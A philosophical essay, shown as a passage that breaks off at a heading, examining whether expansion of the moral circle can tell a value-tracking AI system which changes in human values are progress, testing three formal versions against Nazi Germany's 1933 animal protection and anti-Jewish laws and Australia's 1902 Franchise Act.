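# Moral circle expansion as a test of whether a change in AI values is progress

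## The expanding circle and how a machine would check it

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person, a society or an AI system treats as mattering for their own sake. A being inside the circle has moral standing. Many philosophers, and probably many more non-philosophers, describe moral progress as the growth of this circle. In their account, people once cared for their kin and tribe, later for their nation, and later still for foreigners, other races and animals. If they are right, anyone could check whether a change of values was an improvement by comparing who counted before and after it, without first settling the hard questions of ethics.

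Such a check would be especially useful to developers of a value-tracking system, an AI system whose values they update to follow or anticipate changes in human values. Human values change for the worse as well as for the better, so the developers need a way to distinguish the two. One of the simplest candidates is the expansion test, which counts a change in values as progress if it widens the moral circle and as regress if it narrows it.

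### From Lecky to Singer

The image of an expanding circle comes from the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky's *History of European Morals* (1869). Lecky believed that human beings have an inborn moral sense, so he had to explain why whole peoples had approved of infanticide, gladiatorial shows and slavery. He answered that the ages share "not a unity of standard, or of acts, but a unity of tendency", a passage that *The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) uses as an epigraph. In Lecky's account, benevolence starts with the family, then extends to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally the animals. He thought that every age recognises extending benevolence in this direction as virtue, even though the ages differ on how far it has to reach.

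Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher already known for *Animal Liberation*, took up the image a century later and tried to explain why the circle should grow. Evolutionary biology gave some reason to expect the opposite, since natural selection favours animals that help their kin and those who will return the favour. Singer answers that reasoning is like an escalator, because someone who steps on meaning to travel a few metres finds it difficult to get off before the end. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" convinces nobody else. Each of them therefore has to argue from a standpoint at which their own interests count for no more than those of anyone else in the group. The same reasoning then applies between groups. If "because it is mine" is no justification between two villagers, it is hard to see how it becomes one between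 two societies. Singer extends the argument to all of humanity and then beyond it, because species seems to him as arbitrary a boundary as race.

Singer thinks the circle should stop expanding at sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. He argues that imagining oneself in the place of a tree or a mountain "yields a perfect blank", so there is nothing to take into account. He admits that earlier thinkers were just as sure of their own stopping places, and that he may be as short-sighted as they were.

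One of his historical examples is simple enough to run the test on. In many parts of Europe, the state once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. The French National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Code Napoléon limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same right, and in 1819 France dropped that restriction. The expansion test counts the abolition as progress, the restriction as regress, and its removal as progress, and few people today would disagree.

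In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2018) start from a list of ten changes that appear to be moral progress. Five concern who counts morally and how much: the retreat of slavery that began with British abolition, the decline of the most serious racial and ethnic discrimination, political rights for all adult citizens, equal rights for women, and better treatment of some animals. The other five include the end of the cruellest punishments, the rule of law and a long fall in homicide. Buchanan and Powell think greater inclusion may well be the most important kind of moral progress, and most of their book is about it.

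That half of the list is the best argument for the expansion test. Abolition, the emancipation of women and laws against cruelty to animals are among the moral changes people feel surest about, and all of them gave more weight to beings who had been ignored or discounted. It is hard to think of an equally celebrated change that excluded a group of people. A rule that favours inclusion also usually risks the less harmful mistake. Buchanan and Powell allow that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one. A society can do almost anything to a person it regards as a thing, whereas extending that status to things mostly wastes effort, though the waste can be serious.

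Buchanan and Powell would still reject the test, because they hold that shrinking the circle is sometimes progress. They also suggest, as a charitable reading, that Singer may not have meant the circle as a complete definition of progress.

### Why a value-tracking system would want the rule

A system that follows human values should expect large changes in them. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) observe that moral revolutions have happened before and so will plausibly happen again. They sort possible responses into eight kinds without endorsing any. Some changes in values will be bad. According to Gibbard's review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell find no uniform tendency towards inclusion. They find that concern for outsiders spreads in mild conditions and shrinks when people believe times are harsh.

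The obvious way for the system to check whether a change was an improvement is to ask people, but they may judge it by standards they adopted as part of the change. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes a similar difficulty in science. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, model solutions and standards of proof, and that a scientific revolution replaces the standards along with the theory. Scientists on both sides may reason faultlessly by their own standards. The new theory looks like progress to people who have adopted its standards, but it may not have looked that way to anyone before.

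Several philosophers have applied this model to morals. The most thorough attempt is Robert Baker's book *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019). According to McCullough's review, Baker means the comparison with Kuhn to be direct. Baker takes a moral paradigm to be the framework of communal standards by which people praise and blame. Reformers leave the paradigm in place and change how people apply it, as the American campaigners against duelling did. A paradigm can also drift under outside pressure without anyone intending the result, which is how Baker explains why illegitimate birth lost its stigma. In a moral revolution, dissidents set out to replace the paradigm itself, and Baker's example is gay rights. Pleasants, in a paper also called *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, applies the same Kuhnian ideas to changes in whom people regard as their moral equals.

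Suppose a system surveys a country before and after the gay rights movement. Most respondents in the earlier survey call the acceptance of same-sex couples a decline, and most in the later one call it an advance. Each majority is applying its own standards, so the surveys can't show whether the change was progress. The steps by which the change happened can't show this either, because a revolution and what Baker calls a counterrevolution, in which dissidents try to replace the dominant paradigm with an existing, less dominant one, can go through the same steps. In both, critics can find cases that the ruling view handles badly, spread an alternative, and get it into rules and laws, until people eventually stop using the old vocabulary.

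The expansion test seems neutral in this quarrel, since a machine can check who is in the circle without adopting either side's standards, but its neutrality is disputed. Lecky hoped for much the same neutrality when he wrote that standards differ between ages but the tendency does not. Baker, in the passages McCullough quotes, denies that a common morality exists or ever did. If Baker is right, "wider is better" is also one party's standard, held by the winning side in the countries that abolished slavery, and a slaveholder of 1850 would not have agreed to be judged by it.

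I do not think this sinks the test.

A rule can be correct even if only one party holds it, and a machine can apply it without polling anyone. Because the test's neutrality is in doubt, the case for it has to rest on how well it judges actual changes in values.

### Standing and weight, attitudes and conduct

In *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), the philosopher Rafael Ruiz argues that picturing a circle, with each being either in or out, conflates two questions. The first is which beings have any moral standing, which Ruiz calls the circle's width. The second is how much the interests of a being with standing count compared with the similar interests of others. This is the being's moral weight, and Ruiz calls it the circle's depth.

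Two moral circles can include the same beings but give their interests very different weight. Ruiz pictures Singer's ethics as a cylinder, in which comparable interests weigh the same whoever has them. Singer holds that a given amount of pain counts equally in a mouse and a human being, though he does not think the two should receive the same treatment, since people have interests in education or in their plans that no mouse has. Ruiz contrasts this with a cone, in which everyone may count but weight declines from the self and the family towards strangers and animals, and he names the American philosopher Shelly Kagan as a defender of such a view. Kagan fits the description only loosely, because his hierarchy is based on mental capacity and gives foreigners no less weight for being foreign. The cone is a better picture of ordinary partiality.

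Singer takes an example of people without moral standing from the ecologist Aldo Leopold. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave girls on one rope, and no question of right or wrong arose because the girls were property. His wife did have standing in the ethics of the day, but nobody would say that she counted equally with her husband. Ruiz makes this point about women in general. Few societies treated them as having no standing at all, like a rock, so much of the later progress consisted of women being given more moral weight. A test that checks only who has standing would miss that progress.

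Buchanan and Powell similarly distinguish standing from status, and they recognise that each can expand. More beings may come to count at all, and more may come to have the highest status. In their usage, status can include rights that other beings lack, as well as weightier interests. A single number for weight does not capture a right very well, so any machine that works with such numbers will miss some of what people fought over.

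A society's circle also looks different depending on whether one judges by what people say or by what they do. Singer remarked that the brotherhood of man had become part of official rhetoric, but that practice lagged far behind. When he wrote, the average American consumed about 2,000 pounds of grain a year, much of it indirectly through meat, and the average Indian about 450, while people elsewhere starved. Conduct can also change before attitudes do. The emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free men throughout the empire in 212, but some historians suspect that he wanted taxes, soldiers and quiet provinces. If they are right, Buchanan and Powell would not call the change moral progress in the full sense, a term they reserve for changes that involve people's moral capacities.

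A value-tracking system could use professed values or conduct as evidence, and neither is clearly better. Professed values are easy to find in text but also easy to fake. Conduct is harder to fake, but it reflects prices and policing as well as values. Homicide in Europe fell about fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. If stronger states and growing markets explain the early part of that fall, as Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker have suggested, a machine that inferred values from conduct alone would report a change in values that had not yet happened.

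### Three versions of the test

A machine needs numbers to run the test. Let wᵢ be the weight a society gives group i, on a scale from 0 (the group's interests count for nothing) to 1 (they count fully), and let nᵢ be the number of beings in the group. "Widening the circle" can mean at least three things.

- Counting version: choose a threshold t, and treat a group as having standing when wᵢ > t. A change is progress if more groups lie above t after it than before, and regress if fewer do.
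- Total-weight version: add up T = Σ nᵢwᵢ over all groups. A change is progress if T rises and regress if T falls.
- No-loser version: a change is progress if wᵢ rises for at least one group and falls for none, and regress if it falls for at least one and rises for none. If some groups gain and others lose, there is no verdict.

The no-loser version is related to the Pareto criterion in economics and is the strictest of the three. If group sizes stay fixed, any change that passes it also passes the total-weight version, because at least one group gains weight and none loses any. Such a change can't lower the count either, but it may leave it the same, as when women who already have standing gain weight. The versions give opposite results only when one group gains and another loses.

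An imaginary port city has citizens, foreign labourers and draught horses. A new government passes humane laws for the horses and strips the labourers of most of their protection.

| Group | Size | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Foreign labourers | 500 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horses | 200 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

With the threshold at 0.1, two groups have standing before the change and three have it after, so the change counts as progress under the counting version. Total weight falls from 1,000 + 400 + 10 = 1,410 to 1,000 + 150 + 80 = 1,230, which counts as regress. The horses gain and the labourers lose, so the no-loser version doesn't classify the change.

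Small adjustments change these results. If the threshold is raised to 0.35, the labourers drop out as the horses come in, so the count stays at two. If it is raised to 0.5, the horses never get in, and the counting version gives regress. The total-weight verdict depends on the number of horses. The labourers lose 500 × 0.5 = 250 units and each horse gains 0.35, so in a city with 715 or more horses, the same treatment of the labourers counts as progress.

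### What the machine needs before it can start

Somebody has to supply the list of groups, and the list can decide the result. Under the counting version, a designer who lists cart horses and riding horses separately gets two admissions to the circle instead of one. The total-weight version avoids this problem because the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole group. The no-loser version can miss losses when the groups are too broad. If half the labourers gain 0.2 and the other half lose 0.2, a list with a single entry for labourers shows no change and no losers. But a list fine enough to name every individual would show a loser in almost any real change, so the machine would hardly ever return a verdict.

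The test can't register a gain or loss for a group missing from its list. Singer points out that the eighteenth-century appeal to "brotherhood", though enlightened, now shows an obvious male bias. A list from the same period might well have left out women, which is one more reason to doubt that the test is neutral between the two sides.

The total-weight version also needs the size of each group, and very large groups can outweigh everything else. A common estimate puts the number of living insects at around ten quintillion. If the weight of each insect rises from zero to one billionth while the weight of each human falls from 1 to 0, total weight rises from a little over 8 billion to 10 billion, and the test records progress. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) argues that three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems, by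 Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, endorse general principles that invite a radical demotion of human interests, although all three settle for fairly conservative solutions. Total weight also rises if a country doubles its stock of chickens and gives each bird the same tiny weight as before, even though nobody's values have changed, so a designer should hold group sizes fixed across the comparison.

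Psychologists measure the moral weights that living people assign with a questionnaire, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues introduced in 2016. Respondents see thirty entities, ranging from relatives through foreigners and criminals to animals, plants and parts of the natural environment. They place each one in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside altogether. These positions score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the sum, between 0 and 90, measures how expansive a person's morality is. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* recommends the scale to animal advocates for learning how people include and exclude animals.

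The overall score would be a poor input for the expansion test, because it stays the same if someone moves refugees from the outer circle to the fringes and a tree from the fringes to the outer circle. The answers on single entities are more useful, and dividing them by three gives weights of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. But the questionnaire doesn't guarantee that the step from "outside" to "fringes" is as big as the step from "outer" to "inner". This is a problem for the total-weight version, which needs equal steps to set one group's gain against another's loss, but not for the no-loser version, which requires only the direction in which each group moved.

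The scale records the attitudes of respondents, so it can't be used on historical groups such as the French National Assembly of 1790. For past societies, a machine would have to estimate weights from statutes, speeches and court records, which again requires choosing between professed values and conduct. The range from 0 to 1 is also a simplification, because it excludes negative weights. Ruiz thinks that people have sometimes given beings negative weight, treating the destruction of enemy soldiers or swarming insects as good in itself. If a society moves from relishing an enemy's death to being indifferent to it, that change matters, but the scale would record a weight of 0 both before and after.

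### Wrong passes, wrong fails and no verdict

A value-tracking system that relies on the test would adopt worse values after a wrong pass, in which the test classifies regress as progress. After a wrong fail, in which the test classifies progress as regress, the system would keep values that people had rightly given up.

To call one of the test's verdicts wrong, we need a judgement that doesn't come from the test. Buchanan and Powell begin with particular changes that seem clearly to be progress and check general theories against them. The same method suits the expansion test, provided judgement on the cases is firm. Its weakness, which Kuhn's model would predict, is that the people judging abolition today all grew up with the standards that abolition helped to establish.

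The test sometimes gives no verdict, and not only for mixed changes under the no-loser version. Europeans once condemned lending money at interest and later stopped condemning it. Buchanan and Powell count that as progress, but no group entered the circle, left it or changed in weight, so none of the three versions detects a change. Ruiz adds cases such as a better understanding of consent. A defender of the circle could stretch the metaphor to cover these cases, but Ruiz argues that "expanding the circle" would then become another name for moral progress, and a machine could no longer check for one by measuring the other.

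## Germany in 1933: animals protected, people excluded

In 1933, within ten months of taking office, Hitler's government passed Germany's first national animal protection law and began to drive Jewish Germans out of public life. Germany thus came close to the imaginary port city that passed humane laws for its horses while stripping its foreign labourers of protection. Almost nobody now regards the change in values behind these measures as progress, so any version of the expansion test that classifies it as progress gives the wrong result.

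### The laws in order

| Date | Animals | Jewish Germans |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 1933 | | Civil service law dismisses officials of "non-Aryan" descent |
| 21 April 1933 | Slaughter law requires stunning | The same law makes kosher slaughter a crime |
| August 1933 | Göring announces an end to experiments on live animals in Prussia | |
| 24 November 1933 | Animal Protection Law | |
| 15 September 1935 | | Nuremberg Laws remove political rights and ban mixed marriages |

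The exclusion of people came first. The civil service law (translated in the University of Bern's *Law for the Re-Establishment of Lifelong Civil Service*) forced officials who were not "of Aryan descent" into retirement, unless they had been officials since August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. A regulation issued four days after the law (Jewish Virtual Library, *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*) made a single Jewish parent or grandparent enough for dismissal.

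The slaughter law came two weeks after the civil service law. In Tschentscher's translation, *Law About the Slaughter of Animals*, it required slaughterers to "numb" warm-blooded animals before bleeding them and set a penalty of a fine or up to six months in prison. Jewish religious law calls for slaughter without prior stunning. The German text, *Gesetz über das Schlachten von Tieren* in the United Nations' FAOLEX database of food and farming law, makes an exception for emergencies but none for religion.

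In August, Hermann Göring, who headed the Prussian government, banned vivisection, or experiments on live animals. On the 28th, he told radio listeners that anyone who continued to treat animals as "inanimate commodities" would go to a concentration camp, according to the translation in ARPLAN's *Cruelty against animals will and must disappear…* (2022). The Evening Post's *Ban on Vivisection* (1933) reported in October that the ban did not cover the production of serums.

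The Animal Protection Law of 24 November replaced the ban with a system of permits and also regulated how people treated animals outside laboratories. Section 1 forbade people to torture an animal unnecessarily, meaning without a reasonable, justified purpose, or to maltreat it brutally. Twelve specific prohibitions followed, including bans on overworking an animal, neglecting it until it suffered considerable pain, abandoning a pet to be rid of it, training dogs on live cats, force-feeding poultry and tearing the legs off living frogs. German History in Documents and Images publishes the full text as *Animal Protection Law (November 24, 1933)*.

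Painful experiments now needed permission, which the interior minister could grant to institutions with a qualified head. Researchers had to use anaesthesia unless the purpose of the experiment absolutely ruled it out, and they could use horses, dogs, cats or monkeys only if no other animal would work. Torturing an animal carried a sentence of up to two years in prison, and experimenting without permission carried up to six months.

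The imperial penal code of 1871 punished cruelty to animals only if it took place in public and offended those who saw it, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The first German animal welfare law*. While that code in effect protected the onlookers, the 1933 law, on paper, protected animals for their own sakes, which is very nearly the definition of moral standing. *Understanding Nazi Animal Protection and the Holocaust* (Arluke and Sax, 1992) reports that German legal writers described this as a new legal concept.

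The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 completed the series of exclusionary laws. The Reich Citizenship Law, printed in German History in Documents and Images, reserved full political rights for people "of German or kindred blood". Its companion law forbade Jews to marry or have sexual relations with other Germans and, according to the collection's summary in *The Reich Citizenship Law (September 15, 1935)*, to employ "Aryan" maids under forty-five.

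### Running the three versions

The weights in the next table are invented to show how each version of the test handles this kind of change. They do not measure what Germans believed.

| Group | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Jewish Germans | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jewish Germans | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dogs | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory animals | 0 | 0.2 |

With the threshold for standing at 0.15, three groups have standing before the change and all five have it after, so the change is progress under the counting version. Jewish Germans lose more than three quarters of their weight, but this doesn't affect the count because they stay just above the threshold. Even if their final weight is 0, which is where the regime's policy led within a decade, the count still rises from three to four. Under the counting version, a society that had decided to murder one of its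 groups would still have made progress if two other groups had gained standing.

A higher threshold helps, but only by luck. At 0.25, Jewish Germans drop out as dogs come in, so the count stays at two. At 0.5, the count falls from two to one, which is the right answer. But no animal in the table has standing at that threshold, so the measure could never show a first step in their favour.

The change correctly fails the total-weight version if each group counts once, because the sum falls from 2.2 to 2.0. But the version as defined multiplies each weight by the size of the group. About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, so they lose 500,000 × 0.7 = 350,000 units. Each farm animal gains 0.1, so 3.5 million farm animals are enough to offset the loss. Germany had tens of millions of cattle and pigs, so the change passes easily. It would still pass if the weight of Jewish Germans fell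 to 0, because 4.5 million animals would be enough to offset that loss.

Under the no-loser version, the change does not pass, because one group has lost weight, but it does not count as regress either, because three groups have gained. A value-tracking system would be safe here if it changed its values only after a pass, but not if its developers treated "no verdict" as permission to go ahead. A rule that no group may fall below some minimum of protection would have ruled out the change, if the designers had known where to set the minimum.

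The result also depends on how the system divides up the history. If it checks one law at a time, the no-loser version classifies the civil service law as regress and the Animal Protection Law as progress, and plenty of people would accept both verdicts. The animal law stayed in force until 1972, decades after the regime fell, and according to *German Animal Welfare Act* by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, its successor took over essential provisions. Checking law by law lets the system accept the good half of the change and reject the bad half only if each law affects just the groups it appears to be about, and the slaughter law affected others too.

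### Did the animals really gain?

A defender of the test can answer that the figures in the table are wrong. If the Nazis merely used animals for other purposes, the animals' weights never rose, and the circle only shrank. Without the animals' gains, the change is regress under the total-weight and no-loser versions. It still isn't under the counting version, because Jewish Germans remain above the threshold at 0.2, but a defender could give up that version.

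For the slaughter law, this answer is well supported. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *The beginning of the end of German Jewry* treats animal protection as a pretext and explains that German Jews had been fighting attempts to ban kosher slaughter since the mid-nineteenth century. The historian Dan Michman, in a commentary also included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Restrictions on Kosher Ritual Slaughter in Holland*, notes that such bans were among the first measures the Germans took at home and in every country they occupied. Concern for animals is a poor explanation for why an occupying army would impose these bans so early.

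The campaign against vivisection had a similar history. Arluke and Sax trace it to the circle around the composer Richard Wagner, whose followers in the 1880s equated vivisectors with Jews. When Göring issued his decree, he blamed "people alien to the nation" for a legal system that treated animals as dead things. The November law contains no such language, as German History in Documents and Images notes, but its limits on experiments appealed to people who already thought of experimental medicine as Jewish.

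More recent historians have shifted attention from antisemitism to control. In *Bred for the Reich* (De Gruyter), Mieke Roscher argues that Nazi animal policy had little to do with kindness, and that officials cared about bloodlines, productivity and usefulness in war. From 1939 the army called up dogs for inspection much as it called up men, and it conscripted horses by the million. Roscher's earlier article, *Veterinary Medicine and Animal Welfare Discourses in the Third Reich* (2017), describes how leading vets helped to force the more radical animal protectionists into line and tied animal welfare to the wealth of the nation. If she is right, many of the animals the law protected mattered for what they contributed to the German people and did not have standing in the strict sense.

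There was also a gap between the law and what people did. Replying to Arluke and Sax in the same journal, the writer Roberta Kalechofsky argued that there was no evidence that the Nazis cut back on vivisection, and noted that the medical journal *The Lancet* had seen nothing in the new rules for antivivisectionists to celebrate. The November law lets the head scientist decide whether an experiment rules out anaesthesia, and it exempts routine work on vaccines and serums altogether. Arluke and Sax themselves say it is unclear how seriously officials enforced the rules, particularly outside Prussia.

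All of this makes the animals' gains smaller, but probably doesn't erase them. Until 1943, officials kept issuing detailed rules on animals, and many of these rules had no obvious use against Jews or in war. Before a 1936 rule on killing lobsters and crabs in restaurants, two men in the interior ministry wrote a scholarly treatise on the most humane method. Kalechofsky's argument from loopholes is also weaker than she suggests, since a government may sincerely want to protect animals and still give way to its scientists, as most governments have done.

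The defender needs the animals' gains to be very small. Even if laboratory animals gained nothing, the count in the table would still rise from three to four because of the livestock. If each farm animal gained only a tenth of the amount in the table, the gains to 35 million of them would still outweigh the loss to half a million people, and Germany had more than 35 million farm animals.

The defender could instead insist that a gain counts only if the motive was concern for the animals. This fits the definition of the moral circle, but the verdict then depends on whether the Nazis were sincere. Arluke and Sax called that question unanswerable, even though they were writing half a century later and could draw on diaries, memoirs and a large historical literature. A system that has to judge a change while it is happening would be in a worse position than they were.

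### How one set of ideas could do both

Arluke and Sax think that the two policies were connected, and give three reasons. If they are right, the system can't assume that it will rarely meet the combination. First, many leading Nazis seem to have been fond of animals and contemptuous of people; Goebbels wrote in his diary that his dog was the only real friend one has in the end. Second, animal protection provided legal cover for attacks on Jews. The third reason is the most interesting for the expansion test: Nazi thinking weakened the moral boundary between people and animals and ranked living things by their supposed purity, so it could place some animals above some people.

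The same ranking that placed dogs higher placed some people lower, and it also ranked some animals below others. *Hitler's dogs* (Spröer, 2020), an article about a book by the journalist Jan Mohnhaupt, reports that the Nazi writer Will Vesper called cats the "Jews among the animals" because they stalk songbirds. An animal could also lose its protection because of who owned it. After September 1941 the regime forbade Jews to keep pets, and the Jewish diarist Victor Klemperer and his wife had to have their tomcat killed. Mohnhaupt writes that leading Nazis saw no contradiction between protecting animals and committing crimes against humanity, and even felt that they belonged to a moral elite.

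In a reply to Arluke and Sax, the historian Paul Bookbinder found the same reasoning in the work of Carl Schmitt, the regime's most prominent legal theorist. On Bookbinder's reading, Schmitt made guilt depend on how valuable whatever was harmed was to society. By this reasoning, harming an animal created guilt because animals had value, but nothing done to Jews could be a crime because they were considered to have none. Bookbinder adds that others, not Schmitt, drew the final conclusion from this.

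Some of Arluke and Sax's evidence is weak. They say that the film *Triumph of the Will* superimposed images of rats on Jews, but Sol Gittleman, who taught Judaic studies and had watched several versions, replied that he had never seen such a scene. They also read the November law as requiring owners to kill old and sick animals, which they compare with the later murder of disabled people. But the relevant provision only forbids people to pass on or acquire a frail animal whose life has become a torment, unless they intend to kill it immediately and painlessly.

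Kalechofsky also objected that Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries had banned kosher slaughter too, often from antisemitism, without becoming Nazi states. James Serpell, who studied relations between people and animals at Cambridge, observed that a society can deny some people's humanity without thinking any better of animals, as many have in the past. The German veterinary scientist Helmut Meyer argued that if the Nazis had really put people and animals on one level, the laws against cruelty should have protected the people they reduced to animals, but those people fared much worse than animals did.

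Arluke answered that he and Sax had never claimed that one policy caused the other, only that both happened at once and that the blurred boundary between humans and animals made them easier to combine. That weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on the expansion test, because the test has trouble with any case where one group gains moral standing while another loses it. Meyer's point also supports the claim, since Jews were classed with animals but ranked below them, and so did not get the protection animals had.

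If the third explanation is even partly right, checking one law at a time is much less appealing. A value-tracking system is meant to learn values, and one that learned compassion for animals from Göring's decree would learn it from a text that presents this compassion as a trait of the Aryan peoples and its absence as foreign.

### What a system reading laws and speeches could have known

The losses of Jewish Germans were public. A system that read German statutes in chronological order would have reached the civil service law, with its clause about Aryan descent, before any of the new animal laws. The counting version fails even with this evidence, because it can only count how many beings are above a threshold.

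The slaughter law is harder to interpret because its text mentions animals, stunning and penalties but does not show that the law would harm any people. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes ritual slaughter as the law's unofficial target and adds that several German states had banned the practice before the Nazis came to power. Bavaria did so in 1930, under a democratic constitution, and its law served as the model for the national one. Several democracies require stunning today. Governments with quite different aims can therefore pass laws with the same wording, and a system that learns weights from the wording alone will score those laws the same.

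Other documents show the law's purpose more clearly. Arluke and Sax quote what they call the law's preamble from a legal commentary published in 1944. It says that killing animals without anaesthesia was universal among Jews, though not confined to them, and that it offended German feeling. Jews understood the law's purpose immediately. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's 1933 report *Schechita Made Impossible Throughout Germany* called the law a virtual prohibition of kosher slaughter and the fulfilment of a threat often made in Nazi propaganda. Orthodox rabbis had sent out a circular on the subject four weeks before the law appeared.

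*TIME*'s *Bears, Monkeys & Göring*, written when the Animal Protection Law was new, connected the two series of laws from outside Germany. It opens by remarking that members of Hitler's government had been speaking out against cruelty to animals ever since people began accusing the storm troopers of cruelty to humans. A system that had read widely enough could have made the same connection that week.

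But a system reading the opinions of the time would also have found a great deal of praise for the November law. Meyer, in his comment on Arluke and Sax, says that the law met only with acclaim in Germany and that foreign animal protectionists admired it too. He thinks that winning this praise was one of the law's main purposes, since the government did not yet feel secure and wanted to look humane. A system that weighted every opinion equally would have found the Jewish news agency heavily outnumbered. Even after the war, the slaughter law had respectable defenders. JTA's *Campaign to Restore Hitler's Ban on Shechitah Grows in Germany* reports that the mayor of Frankfurt, who also led the German Animal Protection League, asked the government to cancel the 1946 Allied decree that had made kosher slaughter legal again. Some German experts thought that the 1933 law would then take effect again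 automatically, on the ground that it had been a humane measure.

In later years, a system that relied on published texts would have made a different mistake. The regime did not announce the murder of the Jews in its statutes, so the system would have inferred that the regime gave Jews a low moral weight, when its conduct showed that the weight was zero. According to Robert Jay Lifton's research on the Auschwitz doctors, which Bookbinder cites, SS medical staff grew bacteria on flesh from murdered prisoners because animal meat was too valuable to use.

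### Concern for animals and prejudice against people

The psychologist Harold Herzog, in his reply to Arluke and Sax, applied the case to Singer's expanding circle. The Nazis' concern for animals did not grow out of concern for human rights, so people do not always extend concern to all human beings before they extend it to animals. Herzog added that this does not weaken Singer's arguments for animal liberation. It counts only against the belief that someone who comes to care about animals must have advanced morally.

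The philosopher Bernard Rollin, commenting in the same issue, denied any lawlike connection in either direction. Gandhi and Albert Schweitzer cared about both animals and people, while many who hurt animals for a living treat people decently. Rollin thought the connection depends on the moral ideology of the time and place, which can combine almost any attitude with almost any other.

Surveys of living people do show a connection between attitudes toward animals and attitudes toward other people, and it is mostly reassuring. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism, the practice of giving beings different moral worth because of their species. Across five studies with online and student samples, they found that speciesism was a stable attitude and that people who scored higher on it also tended to score higher on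 racism, sexism and homophobia.

Dhont, Hodson and Leite (2016), in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*, found that speciesism and ethnic prejudice were correlated in Belgium, Britain and the United States. They attributed the link mainly to social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. People who favor hierarchy among humans also tend to favor it between humans and animals.

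*Animals Are People Too* (Park and Valentino, 2019) reports a similar pattern in American politics. People who supported animal rights were more likely to favour help for disadvantaged groups, and states with stronger protection for animals tended to have stronger protection for people.

If these findings held everywhere, Nazi Germany would be a rare exception, and a rise in the moral weight given to animals would usually be a good sign for vulnerable people too. There are two reasons for caution. The studies compare people or states with one another, whereas the expansion test judges changes in a society over time. They also come from countries where the case for animals is mostly liberal or left-wing, as the sociologist James Jasper said of the animal rights movement in his comment on Arluke and Sax, while the Nazis made a right-wing case. Rollin's view would predict a positive correlation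 between concern for animals and concern for vulnerable people where the case for animals is liberal or left-wing, and allow a negative one where it is right-wing.

A large minority of people do not fit the average. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021), in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, ran three studies with a total of 985 participants and compared the moral worth each person gave to animals and nature with the worth they gave to marginalised or stigmatised groups. More than a third valued nature more highly. These participants were also more inclined than the others to see minds in animals and less inclined to see them in people from those groups, which resembles, in a milder form, the pattern that Arluke and Sax describe.

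Valuing nature above human outgroups is very different from persecuting anyone, and nothing in the study suggests that a third of its participants were potential Nazis. But the study is awkward for the expansion test, because people who favoured nature and people who favoured human outgroups assigned the same total moral worth. An overall score would therefore hide a real difference between them, as in the earlier example of the refugees and the tree.

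## Voting laws that admitted some groups and excluded others

The German case leaves room for argument, because the change took several laws and the animals may have gained very little. Some voting laws leave much less room, because a single text gave the vote to one group and took it from another, and hardly anyone now doubts that both groups have full moral standing. Children have moral weight without having a vote, but when lawmakers give some adults the vote and refuse it to others because of their sex or race, their choice is good evidence of whose interests they took seriously.

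### Australia's Franchise Act of 1902

The six Australian colonies federated in 1901 and held the first national election under their separate voting laws. In June 1902 the new parliament adopted a uniform rule, the *Commonwealth Franchise Act 1902*. Section 3 gave the vote to British subjects aged twenty-one or over who had lived in Australia for six months, "whether male or female married or unmarried". Section 4 barred every "aboriginal native of Australia Asia Africa or the Islands of the Pacific", and its marginal note reads "Disqualification of coloured races".

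The bar exempted natives of New Zealand, where Māori had been voting since 1867, and anyone with a right to vote under section 41 of the constitution. That section protected the federal vote of any adult who "has or acquires" a vote in state elections. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *History of the Indigenous Vote* (2006), it was meant mainly for the women of South Australia, who had won the vote in 1895. Aboriginal men could vote in four of the six states, and Aboriginal women could vote in South Australia, so a broad reading of section 41 would have covered many of them. Robert Garran, who headed the attorney-general's department, chose the narrowest reading, under which only the few hundred Aboriginal people already on a state roll kept the federal vote.

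Brett (2019), in *From Secret Ballot to Democracy Sausage*, recounts that the government's original bill covered all adults and that Senator Richard O'Connor fought to keep Aboriginal people in it. He warned that Aboriginal voters would otherwise have to tell their sons that they could never vote, however well qualified. The Senate sided with him by a majority of four. The House of Representatives then restored the exclusion of Aboriginal people by twenty-seven votes to five, and O'Connor gave way to avoid losing the whole bill.

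Parliament took decades to remove the Act's restrictions on Indigenous voting. In 1949 it gave the federal vote to Aboriginal people who had served in the armed forces or who could vote in their own state. In 1962 it extended the vote to all Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. Enrolment was already compulsory for other Australians but did not become compulsory for them until 1983.

### Sorting the same people by sex and by race

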